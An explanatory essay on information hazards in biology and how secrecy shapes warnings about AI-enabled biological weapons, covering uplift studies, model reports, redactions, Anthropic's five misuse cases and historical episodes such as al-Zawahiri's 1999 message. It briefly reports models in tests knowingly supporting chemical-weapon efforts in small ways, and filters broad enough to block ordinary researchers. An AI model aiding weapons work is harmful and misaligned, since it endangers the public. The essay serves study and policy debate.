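# Secrecy about dangerous biology and the credibility of warnings about AI and biological weapons

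## What an information hazard is, and why biology is treated as a special case

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory procedures, troubleshoot failed experiments and summarize scientific papers. Researchers use them in work on vaccines and medicines. AI developers, government officials and specialists in biosecurity (the prevention of deliberate or accidental outbreaks) warn that the same models could help someone build a biological weapon. They often leave out which organism they mean, which steps a model makes easier and what their tests found, because an attacker could use those details. They call this problem an "information hazard", a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The omissions may protect the public, but they also make the warnings hard to check.

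A typical warning is *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a June 2026 open letter to American legislators that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped to organise. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with Nobel laureates, DNA manufacturers and former security officials. The signatories ask Congress to make companies check orders for synthetic DNA. They say AI makes this urgent, because they see "a real possibility" that the lack of knowledge that has so far held back would-be attackers "will meaningfully erode" as an obstacle.

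To judge that sentence, a reader would need to know at least five things:

- Who is the actor? An untrained person, a working biologist and a state laboratory face different obstacles.
- Which agent, i.e. which organism or toxin, does the warning concern?
- Which steps does the model make easier, and which stay as hard as before?
- What test supports the claim, and how close was it to the real task?
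- What was the comparison group? People with a model may do well at something that people with a search engine do equally well.

The signatories supply almost none of this. They do cite one kind of test, in which AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, similarly states that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Both results compare AI with experts, and neither measures how much further an attacker would get with the model than without it. To their credit, the signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", and they point out that the case for screening DNA orders is decades old and doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. The vagueness therefore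 does little to weaken the letter's argument for screening, but it matters much more to anyone who cites the letter as evidence about AI.

Press accounts can offer less evidence. For Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reporters asked AI leaders in private which risk worried them most, and almost all named a killer pathogen. The article supports this with a survey of 272 researchers, who put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%. That figure is a forecast, and biological weapons are only one of the dangers it covers. The researchers also counted $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, so an event with no deaths could qualify.

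### Bostrom's definition

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, defined an information hazard as a risk from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that may do harm or enable someone to do it (Bostrom 2011). The definition covers unpublished results but excludes errors and fabrications, although these can also do harm. Someone who issues a warning but withholds the finding behind it as an information hazard therefore implies that the finding is correct, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

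Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by how the information travels. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without specifics. The idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that something is possible can encourage others to repeat it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to material that is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and defenders who discuss the most potent ones shorten the search. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom had in mind implicit information, such as how a firm organises its work or how a bad role model behaves. A detailed account of how a past biological weapons programme divided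 its labour would arguably be another example.

The types of hazard differ in how much an author has to withhold, and the broader the type, the less critics can examine. An author can deal with a data hazard by leaving out a sequence and publishing the rest of the paper, but an idea hazard requires leaving out the concept itself. Attention hazards are the broadest type, because they give authors a reason to avoid citing even public work. They also give a reason to avoid visible secrecy, since Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

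Bostrom's paper catalogues information hazards without estimating how common or serious the harms are. Bostrom concludes that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. The catalogue also includes a reason against withholding information, the "norm hazard", which is the risk that convenient exceptions will wear away the habit of truthful reporting.

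Biosecurity specialists tend to use the term more narrowly than Bostrom does. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a guide by Bakerlee and Alexanian for participants in a course on pandemics, defines an information hazard as true information that makes a global biological catastrophe more likely if it reaches the wrong hands. Bakerlee and Alexanian call this definition broad because they are comparing it with a usage that covers only information that is harmful merely to know or think about. Their definition excludes trade secrets and film spoilers, both of which Bostrom included. It also excludes smaller-scale dangers, such as a detail that would help someone poison a few dozen people, even if there are other good reasons to keep that detail secret.

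### Dual use, threat models, uplift and model reports

Knowledge and tools are "dual use" when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as much of biology does. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that no "bright lines" separate a blacklist of purely harmful facts from everything else. Knowing how a common drug works could help someone trying to defeat it, while an alarming discovery may prompt the work that makes the discovery harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked because malicious users can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A filter that broad also blocks ordinary researchers.

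Dual use also makes intent hard to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic did not assert that the scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries because it feared that identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. This reason concerns fairness to individuals and would apply even if the details were useless to an attacker. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quoted Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had reviewed the findings before their release. Weber called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. But Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Volz that the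 company did not know whether one of the main cases was weapons research. Without the names, readers have little means of judging which account is right.

A "threat model" is an account of who might do harm, by what steps and with what result. Anthropic used two to assess its Mythos 5.1 model. One concerns a person with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. The other concerns the development of novel weapons, where rare expertise is the limiting factor and a model would have to supply it. Evidence about one threat is weak evidence about the other. The choice of threat model also determines what counts as hazardous. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same information may be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state but useless to a lone terrorist who lacks the money, equipment or practical skill to act on it. If the only plausible attackers are few and sophisticated,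 they have probably found the easy ideas already, but if there are many unskilled attackers, many of them may never find even an easy idea alone.

"Uplift" means how much better someone does a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. An uplift study compares people who use a model with people who don't but who usually have internet access. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices finish a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 45 of 100 finish it with the internet and a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and a reader needs both numbers to calculate it. Researchers seldom test the dangerous task itself, partly because doing so, or publishing the results, could breach security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. They test harmless procedures instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, so a critic must judge how closely those procedures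 resemble the dangerous task.

Such studies have had mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which AI substantially helped people with tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon, compared with using only the internet. It also describes earlier studies that found small or no effects, generally without statistical significance. Those studies had few participants and used models that newer ones soon overtook, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The meaning of "uplift" also varies. When Anthropic writes about cyberattacks, it uses the word to mean the additional harm an attacker caused by using AI, which no controlled study measures.

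Many of these claims first appear in a "model report", often called a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides how much to publish. In the summary of its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This specifies the type of actor but gives no number for the uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's safety policy at 43% for transparency about evaluation results. The company aimed to inform governments about models with critical capabilities, but it did not specify what it would tell them or commit to publishing evaluation reports for the models it released.

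### Why biology seems special

Other fields also have dangerous knowledge. Even with perfect information, only something like a large state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Biology lies somewhere between the two. The case for treating it with particular caution rests on three properties, each of which is a matter of degree.

Publication is irreversible. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that if twenty-four people discover something dangerous and keep it to themselves, the twenty-fifth can still release it for good. The danger can also grow after publication. In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish cite the smallpox genome, which scientists put online before anyone could assemble such an organism from scratch. DNA synthesis later became cheap, and by then nobody could take the sequence back. Nobody can recall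 a leaked bomb design or a published software flaw either, but releases differ in how much they add. Lewis and colleagues compare a weapons project to a puzzle in which a piece matters less while many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to find matters most.

Defences against biological threats are slow to build. A software company can usually repair a flaw once it learns of it, but a weakness in the human immune system can't be repaired that way, and a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured. But some protections, such as cleaner indoor air and protective equipment, work against many diseases, and people can build them without knowing the details of any particular threat. Publication can also speed up a defence. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Critics thought the paper should never have been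 published, because mousepox is related to smallpox. Other experts said the paper showed that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

A contagious disease may spread to countries that have no part in a conflict, and to the attacker's own, while a toxin does not reproduce. Lewis and colleagues write that a new botulinum toxin could at worst be a weapon of terror, while a vaccine-resistant smallpox could at worst threaten civilisation. The term "biological weapon" covers both, so a warning that does not say whether the agent is contagious omits much of what determines the scale of the danger, although including this would seldom tell an attacker anything new.

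### The trade-off

The main difficulty is that the details a critic needs to check a claim may also help an attacker. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes this problem in transcripts, the full records of what testers asked a model and what it produced. Outside evaluators can use transcripts to confirm a developer's results and catch faulty methods or misleading conclusions, but the transcripts may also contain hazardous information.

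The conflict is sharper for some details than for others. The agent and the steps are close to what an attacker lacks. The number of participants in a study, their training and the comparison group's tools would be of little practical use to an attacker, but they are among the first things a statistician would ask for. Test results fall in between, since a score contains no instructions but the questions and answers behind it might. Even a score alone can carry some risk, because a report that novices succeeded could persuade someone that the attempt is worthwhile, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense.

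The reasons for secrecy can also be kept secret. Crawford and colleagues complain that crying "Info hazard!" ends discussions by fiat, and that nobody can explain why, because the explanation might be hazardous too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly warns that an exception for information hazards may become "a cover for selective opacity" unless someone specifies who decides and by what criteria.

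Withholding information in good faith can also cause problems. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence, saying that no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited how many groups could work on one. Other laboratories later received strains of the bacterium, and their tests contradicted the original findings on how far the toxin differed from known types and whether existing antitoxins worked.

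## How details disappear between a test and a public warning

A finding about AI and biological weapons usually passes through several people before it reaches the public as a warning. Someone chooses a threat model and a test, then records the result. Colleagues review the result and decide what to release. The developer writes a model report, its staff summarise the report for the press, and an editor writes a headline. Detail is lost at each step, and people at one step often cannot tell what was removed earlier. Some of that detail would be dangerous to publish, but much of it is lost for other reasons.

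### Threat model and choice of test

Some details are missing before anyone runs a test. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve of them and found that only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. xAI's account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon has five steps. Most companies define their danger thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful, so outsiders can't tell whether a test result has crossed the threshold. Stating the threshold in percentage points would not help an attacker. The steps of a scenario are riskier to publish, although xAI evidently judged that a coarse outline was safe.

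Some of the evidence behind threat models is also confidential. According to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and the technical bottlenecks they face is withheld to prevent misuse. Policymakers would have to decide with incomplete information and draw on classified research, which the public cannot access.

The law limits which tests researchers can run. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute the reliance on harmless stand-ins, or "benign proxy tasks", partly to security laws and weapons treaties, and they consider real-world uplift studies the most legally risky. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, particularly data on how states use AI.

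Bengio and colleagues list information hazards beside these legal obstacles, but classification hides evidence that some official has read, while a law that deters a study keeps the evidence from being produced at all. When a company says it cannot present direct evidence that AI helps with weapons, it matters whether the company has seen such evidence or nobody has ever produced any.

The two editions also differ on how strict the law is. The first describes testing as "often prohibited", while the second warns only that researchers "may risk" a violation. The later wording describes legal uncertainty, which can arguably deter cautious researchers from lawful studies.

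Even a fully published test can leave the size of the risk uncertain. Bengio and colleagues point out that most evaluations examine one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. They conclude that it is unclear whether such tests overstate or understate the risk.

### Result and internal review

One example is a set of trials described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans using a detailed marking scheme. The group with the newest models scored "much higher" and made fewer critical errors.

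This account covers the actor, the task and the comparison group. Anthropic did not print the rubric. Printing it would be an obvious hazard, because a marking scheme for a weapons plan tells the reader what a good plan contains. But the text also omits the number of participants, although it gives that number (eight) for a small laboratory pilot.

The model report on Claude Opus 4 contained more figures from the same line of work, but they were hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025) tried to make sense of them for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic put the score of people with the internet alone at 25% and set the level for "significant additional risk" at five times that score, or 125%. That is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and the report did not give the range of the scale.

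Anthropic also reported a "raw uplift" of 0.8 without giving the formula. Ho and Berg would have expected U − C, where U is the score with the model and C the score without it, but they guessed that Anthropic used (U − C) / U. Their guess fits if U is five times C, which gives 4/5, or 0.8. Publishing the formula and the top of the scale would not help anyone make a weapon, and readers need both to work out what result would have counted as alarming.

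Internal review is the step outsiders see least, though Anthropic has explained some of its decisions. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, gives two grounds for redacting text: that it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The redaction notice does not identify which ground applies to each cut, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the missing words concern weapons or business. Anthropic had internal and some external reviewers read the removed text and comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

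Such access can make a gap less troubling. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the nonprofit evaluator METR reported that it had used a version of an Anthropic report containing five passages missing from the public one. It had also seen a draft internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, and it tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. METR's review did not concern biology, however.

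### What model reports contained in 2025, and what they contain now

Ho and Berg's review, published on 13 June 2025, covered eight developers. As far as they could tell, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released nothing about whether they had tested their models for biological risk. Meta had reported testing its models but gave almost no details. Anthropic described ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four evaluations of o3 and o4-mini.

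Outsiders could mainly examine benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common ones. It asks about problems in laboratory work, and virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Because the test's makers had described it publicly, Ho and Berg could spot an apparent mistake in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had called the test saturated, meaning that models had nearly reached its ceiling, when the best score on record was 43.8%.

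They could not do this with most of the other evaluations. OpenAI did not say whether the people who tested its models for biological risk were experts. None of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta said what score on a particular test would be worrying. Model reports often left out how hard the testers had tried to get the best performance from a model, and a low score means little without that information. Outside evaluators sometimes withheld details too, and in two cases they did not name the models they had tested.

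Ho and Berg guessed that developers withheld some of these details to avoid spreading hazardous information, which they thought was probably partly justified. But they doubted that this was "the full story", because the reports also omitted important facts that seemed unlikely to be hazardous. They also noted that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra safety work. A vague report could therefore understate a danger as easily as exaggerate it. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule out the risk.

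Anthropic's reports have since become easier to check. Its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 includes the scale experts used to rate the model's help with weapons scenarios, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biology experts' median rating was 2. The report also gives the cut-offs for its automated tests. On two long virology tasks the cut-off was 0.80 and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, so readers can see that it barely passed the first. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the cut-off was the experts' score of 22.1%, and the model scored 58%. The report names the outside firms that helped build the tests and discloses that the human baseline for one design task came from 57 people.

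Critics used these details to examine Anthropic's conclusions. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the chemical and biological section of that report, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare expertise needed for novel weapons. It also pointed out that this judgement depended on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model on chemical weapons. Anthropic had published the time and computing power it allowed in the 57-person comparison, so the reviewers could put a price on both. They estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times the resources the model had, which might have made the model look weaker than it was, but they could not be certain without more information. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological findings,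 although it had sought one for several other risks.

This does not show progress across the industry. Ho and Berg had already found Anthropic the most forthcoming of the eight developers in 2025. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found that developers and researchers reported chemical and biological results in varying detail, or withheld them entirely because of their sensitivity.

### Press statements and headlines

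When developers address the public, they often announce a decision rather than a measurement. OpenAI described the safeguards on two of its 2025 models as a "precautionary approach" in the absence of "definitive evidence". Anthropic said it could not rule out that further testing of Claude Opus 4 would show dangerous capabilities. Such statements are accurate, but "cannot rule out" is compatible with a probability of 50% or of 1%, and people repeating it could easily shorten it to "can".

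Headlines lose qualifications because they are short. Anthropic wrote in the *Sabotage Risk Report* that two models, in certain tests where they operated a computer, were caught "knowingly supporting — in small ways — efforts toward chemical weapon development" and other serious crimes. Axios ran the story under the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), which omitted both "in small ways" and the fact that these were tests. The article quoted the qualification in full and added that Anthropic considered the risk low but not negligible.

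Reporters also choose which finding to lead with. When Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, most coverage led with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their makers did not intend). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Over eleven months, filters meant to block help with such weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats. Anthropic had published this, so readers of the other stories missed it because of editorial choices.

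### Five reasons for withholding

Developers and researchers have at least five reasons for leaving something out on purpose, and each covers different material:

- **Hazard.** The detail could help an attacker. This is the only information-hazard reason on the list. In Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), an industry body applies it narrowly, advising developers to publish a sample test question and black out only what is potentially hazardous, such as the name of the virus.
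- **Protection of people.** Publication could expose someone to harm. This covers names and whatever else would identify a person.
- **Law and classification.** A developer or researcher may have no right to publish, whatever they think of the danger. Officials with the right clearance may still be able to read the material.
- **Trade secrets.** A competitor could profit from the detail. An outside reviewer bound to confidentiality can often see it.
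- **Contamination.** Models learn from text on the internet. If test questions appear there, a later model may have seen the answers, and its score no longer measures skill.

Preventing contamination is one reason to keep test details secret, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 report gives a clear example. One test asks a model to predict which altered versions of a virus shell will assemble correctly. The virus does not cause disease, and doctors use it to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic says it has high confidence in the test because the sequences are unpublished. An auditor could inspect them without spoiling the test, and this reason for secrecy ends once the developer retires it.

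A developer may withhold a question about a dangerous virus both because it is hazardous and to keep it out of training data. A reader who sees only that the question is missing cannot tell which reason applies, and may well assume hazard because the subject is biological weapons. That assumption gives the developer too much credit when the real reason is commercial, and it may make the missing material seem more frightening than it is.

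### Anthropic's five biology cases

The biology chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is a useful test because the company says what it withholds and why. Anthropic states that it is leaving out the institutions, the countries, and "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved". The only reason it gives is possible harm to the scientists, and it does not mention information hazards at that point.

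Anthropic then names several agents and outlines the research methods. The first case concerns chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, the second an avian influenza virus, and the third orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Perhaps "specific" refers to strains and exact procedures, which could help identify a particular laboratory as well as help an attacker. But Anthropic does not explain what it means by the word, and on a plain reading the chapter discloses some of what the company promises to withhold.

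| Case | Disclosed | Withheld | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chikungunya | Virus; grant application for research to enhance it; plan to do the work at a military institute | Institute, country, name of the platform that supplied access | Harm to the scientists; none specific to the platform |
| 2. Avian influenza | Type of virus; general aim; models used; thousands of messages over several weeks | Strain, institution, country | Harm to the scientist; hazard would also fit the strain, but Anthropic does not cite it |
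| 3. Orthopoxviruses | Group of viruses; state-associated laboratory; grant application drafted in about an hour | Which orthopoxvirus, laboratory, country | Harm to the scientists; hazard possible but not cited |
| 4. Venom toxins | Stated medical purpose; state support; link to export-controlled toxins | Toxins, country, titles of the official assessments it relies on | Harm to the scientist; the titles might reveal the country |
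| 5. Redesigned toxins | National research programme; a bacterial toxin and a viral protein; user's request for vague wording | Toxin, virus, programme, country | Harm to the scientist; hazard possible but not cited |
| Wider search of 30 days' activity | Roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science | How many were worrying; which institutions | None given |

In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked the original requests. The company investigated anyway, partly because civilian researchers were planning the work at a military institute. It found a platform that gave AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Claude later helped edit papers from the chikungunya project. The papers described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, although the grant application had proposed a gain of function. Without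 the papers, an outsider cannot tell whether this description was accurate or meant to hide the nature of the work.

In the second case, Anthropic makes two statements that are hard to reconcile. It writes that all the evidence points to a research plan "in its very early phases", but a little later it presents the case as evidence that active laboratory programmes exist. Both could be true if the group already had the virus and was planning something new with it. Anthropic thinks the group probably had access to samples, but readers have to take that inference on trust. The company is more exact about its model's role, which it describes as mainly clerical help from its weakest class of models.

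In the third case, the missing species matters a good deal because smallpox is far more dangerous than mpox. In Anthropic's account, the application described planned work with live orthopoxviruses, with no indication of which ones. The stated aim was to understand how a virus could be weakened, and the filters did not block the work. Anthropic argues that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus.

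For the venom research, Anthropic refers to "international compliance assessments for this location" that raise concerns about the same class of toxins, but does not name them. Their titles might well reveal the country, so the decision to protect a scientist also prevents readers from checking what may be public documents. The chapter does specify that the compounds in the last two cases are not transmissible, so the compounds themselves could not cause a pandemic.

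In the fifth case, a researcher writing quarterly progress reports with Claude told it to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins "deliberately low fidelity". Anthropic calls this notable, though its own account does not name the toxin or the virus. The researcher may have been hiding a weapons project, but scientists also withhold details because of secrecy rules, competitors and information hazards. Anthropic gives a reason for its own omissions but does not say whether the researcher gave one.

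Anthropic is more cautious in this chapter than elsewhere in the same report, where it places a guided-rocket workshop in northern Yemen and links the developer of a targeting system to China's Academy of Military Sciences. The different treatment may be fair, since the biologists may have done nothing wrong. Naming a country would seldom identify a scientist, though naming it together with a virus and a military institute might. These reasons for caution don't apply to the 30-day search. Anthropic reports that "some" of the roughly 35 efforts had notable dual-use potential, and giving the number would have exposed nobody.

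Anthropic presented the cases as uses of its models that "could support" biological weapons development, and cautioned that they were not evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said in its opening sentence that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". A news story carried by the broadcaster WDBO was more cautious, saying that research by "unnamed actors" "could have led to" such weapons. Both outlets were describing the same public document, so secrecy does not explain the Examiner's stronger wording. But secrecy did prevent both outlets from calling the laboratories to ask what the work was for.

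## The risk of repeating what is already public

Much of what people leave out of warnings about biological weapons is already public, in journals, histories or government reports, and companies point this out when their chatbots give alarming answers. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a Google spokesperson defended several of its model's answers by saying that the information was publicly available and not harmful. The defence has some force, since repeating a fact that everyone knows reveals nothing. But a fact also counts as public if it appears only in a footnote that forty people have read, and repeating it to a large audience can add to the danger.

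### What repetition adds

This is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. An expert who singles out one fact from the open literature spares an attacker some of the searching and vouches for the fact. Readers have more reason to believe a claim from a virologist or a defence minister than the same claim on an anonymous forum.

An author can also combine facts that were fairly harmless while scattered. Bakerlee and Alexanian are content for students to discuss the fact that some DNA suppliers don't screen orders adequately, but they would treat a list of those suppliers as hazardous. A patient person could perhaps compile the list, but most people would not take the trouble.

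Sometimes a mention is enough to suggest an idea, even without any detail. Lewis and colleagues cite the international agreement, made between the world wars, in which Western powers publicly renounced germ warfare. Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought such weapons useful, and began its own programme.

Bakerlee and Alexanian advise caution about amplifying information that is public but obscure, and consider it generally safe to discuss what is already well known. Telling the two apart is difficult because specialists easily forget how little of their field outsiders have heard of. Bakerlee and Alexanian had their own list of safe topics checked by experienced colleagues.

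### Al-Zawahiri's message

The best-known evidence for attention hazards comes from a looted computer. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter in Kabul, bought two computers for $1,100 in late 2001. Thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell, according to ArtsJournal (2004), which quotes Cullison's later article in The Atlantic. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, was the desktop's main user. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 31 December 2001) described the files. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* noted that American officials had confirmed to the Journal that they were authentic.

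On 15 April 1999, after reading most of a book on chemical and biological weapons, al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. Despite the weapons' extreme danger, he wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had repeatedly voiced concern that they could be "produced simply with easily available materials". The following month the two men started a weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Cullison published the message at length in The Atlantic in September 2004, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces much of it from there.

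The message attributes al-Zawahiri's attention to general alarm, particularly the claim that the weapons were easy to make, and not to the enemy revealing a method or naming a pathogen. A warning can therefore omit every technical detail and still include the claim that interested al-Qaeda. People who write vaguely to be safe often keep that claim because it makes the threat sound urgent.

Not all journalists drew this lesson. Peter Klein, a producer of the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, told WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002) that the message gave him chills, because he took "the enemy" to mean reporters like himself. His report on smallpox can't have prompted the message, since it first aired in October 2000, eighteen months after al-Zawahiri wrote. Klein said that his finished reports would stay the same, because he already left out anything like a recipe. But in the smallpox report, experts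 had explained how simple an attack would be, which is much closer to what al-Zawahiri described than a recipe is.

There are good reasons not to take the message literally. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American intelligence agencies had known since the early 1990s that bin Laden was seeking chemical and biological arms. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center describes al-Qaeda escalating its programme after it moved to Afghanistan in 1996, which implies that the programme had already begun. In 1998 bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and Harmouch (2026) traces the group's work to a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, the former CIA director, thought a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 had aroused al-Qaeda's interest.

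Some of this evidence doesn't distinguish biological weapons from chemical and nuclear ones, so al-Zawahiri may have meant that the biological kind was new to him. He was also trying to persuade a colleague, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for getting it. The safest reading is that Western alarm made biological weapons a higher priority among the options al-Qaeda's leaders were already considering.

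Leitenberg (2009) read more into al-Zawahiri's message, writing in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* that "severely overheated" American discussion had specifically provoked al-Qaeda's efforts, and that scaremongers would deserve much of the blame for any future attack. He was a longtime sceptic of the bioterrorism threat, and the message suited his broader case against exaggeration. Nobody has established whose warnings al-Zawahiri had noticed. One candidate is William Cohen, then the American defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. The evidence that al-Zawahiri had noticed Cohen's warning is thin, consisting mainly of an allegation that someone found a photograph of the broadcast in Afghanistan.

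Public attention to biological weapons did not lead al-Qaeda to acquire one. According to Leitenberg, the group never obtained a strain of anthrax that causes disease, and its work was "incompetent in the extreme". In 2005, however, a presidential commission judged that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies had thought. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 drew much more publicity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use*, numerous copycat hoaxes followed, but bioterrorism as a whole did not increase. A hoax requires no skill, so many of the people who see the publicity can carry one out.

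### Estimating marginal risk

The extra danger from repeating a fact depends on who hears it, what they do and what they would have known anyway. As a rough formula:

marginal risk = N × p × h

Here N is the number of capable readers newly reached, p is the chance that one of them acts on the information, and h is the harm added beyond what that reader could have done with what they would have found anyway. We include h because Lewis and colleagues propose that information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available.

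Suppose an article reaches 500 people with the skill to misuse a certain fact. An obscure fact might be new to 400 of them, while a famous one might be new to only five, who would have found it within minutes of looking. The numbers below are invented, with harm counted in expected deaths.

| Fact repeated | N | p | h | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 400 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
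| Famous | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| Famous, but an expert newly singles it out as the one that matters | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.5 |

Repeating the obscure fact is 8,000 times as dangerous as repeating the famous one, although both are public. In the third row, all 500 readers count as newly reached because the expert's endorsement is new to them, even if the fact isn't. That makes the risk a thousand times as high as when the fact is repeated without an endorsement.

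The formula is better for comparing disclosures than for predicting deaths, because there have been too few biological attacks to estimate p confidently. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. The formula also leaves out the good that publication might do, which an author must weigh against the result.

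"Would have found anyway" often means "would have found later", and the delay matters. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a new weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If everyone will know of it in ten years regardless, publishing it today lengthens the period of exposure by half, from 20 years to 30. This could raise the total risk by 2.5% of its original level, not by 2.5 percentage points, as they conclude. A 10% chance of catastrophe would become 10.25%, which is still a large effect for a single disclosure.

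### The dispute over the milk paper

In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a paper over the American government's objections, partly because the information in it was already public. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had modelled a terrorist attack that contaminated the milk supply with botulinum toxin. *Analyzing a Bioterror Attack on the Food Supply* estimated that such an attack could poison hundreds of thousands of people and recommended ways to make one harder. PNAS planned to publish it at the end of May.

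On 27 May Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the academy not to publish the paper, calling it "a road map for terrorists". The journal postponed publication while academy officials met government representatives, then published the paper online on 28 June. In an accompanying editorial, Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, wrote that a terrorist could already easily find the important information on the internet, while the model could help the people responsible for protecting the food supply. The department still disagreed. Its spokesman said that if the academy was wrong, the department would have to deal with the consequences.

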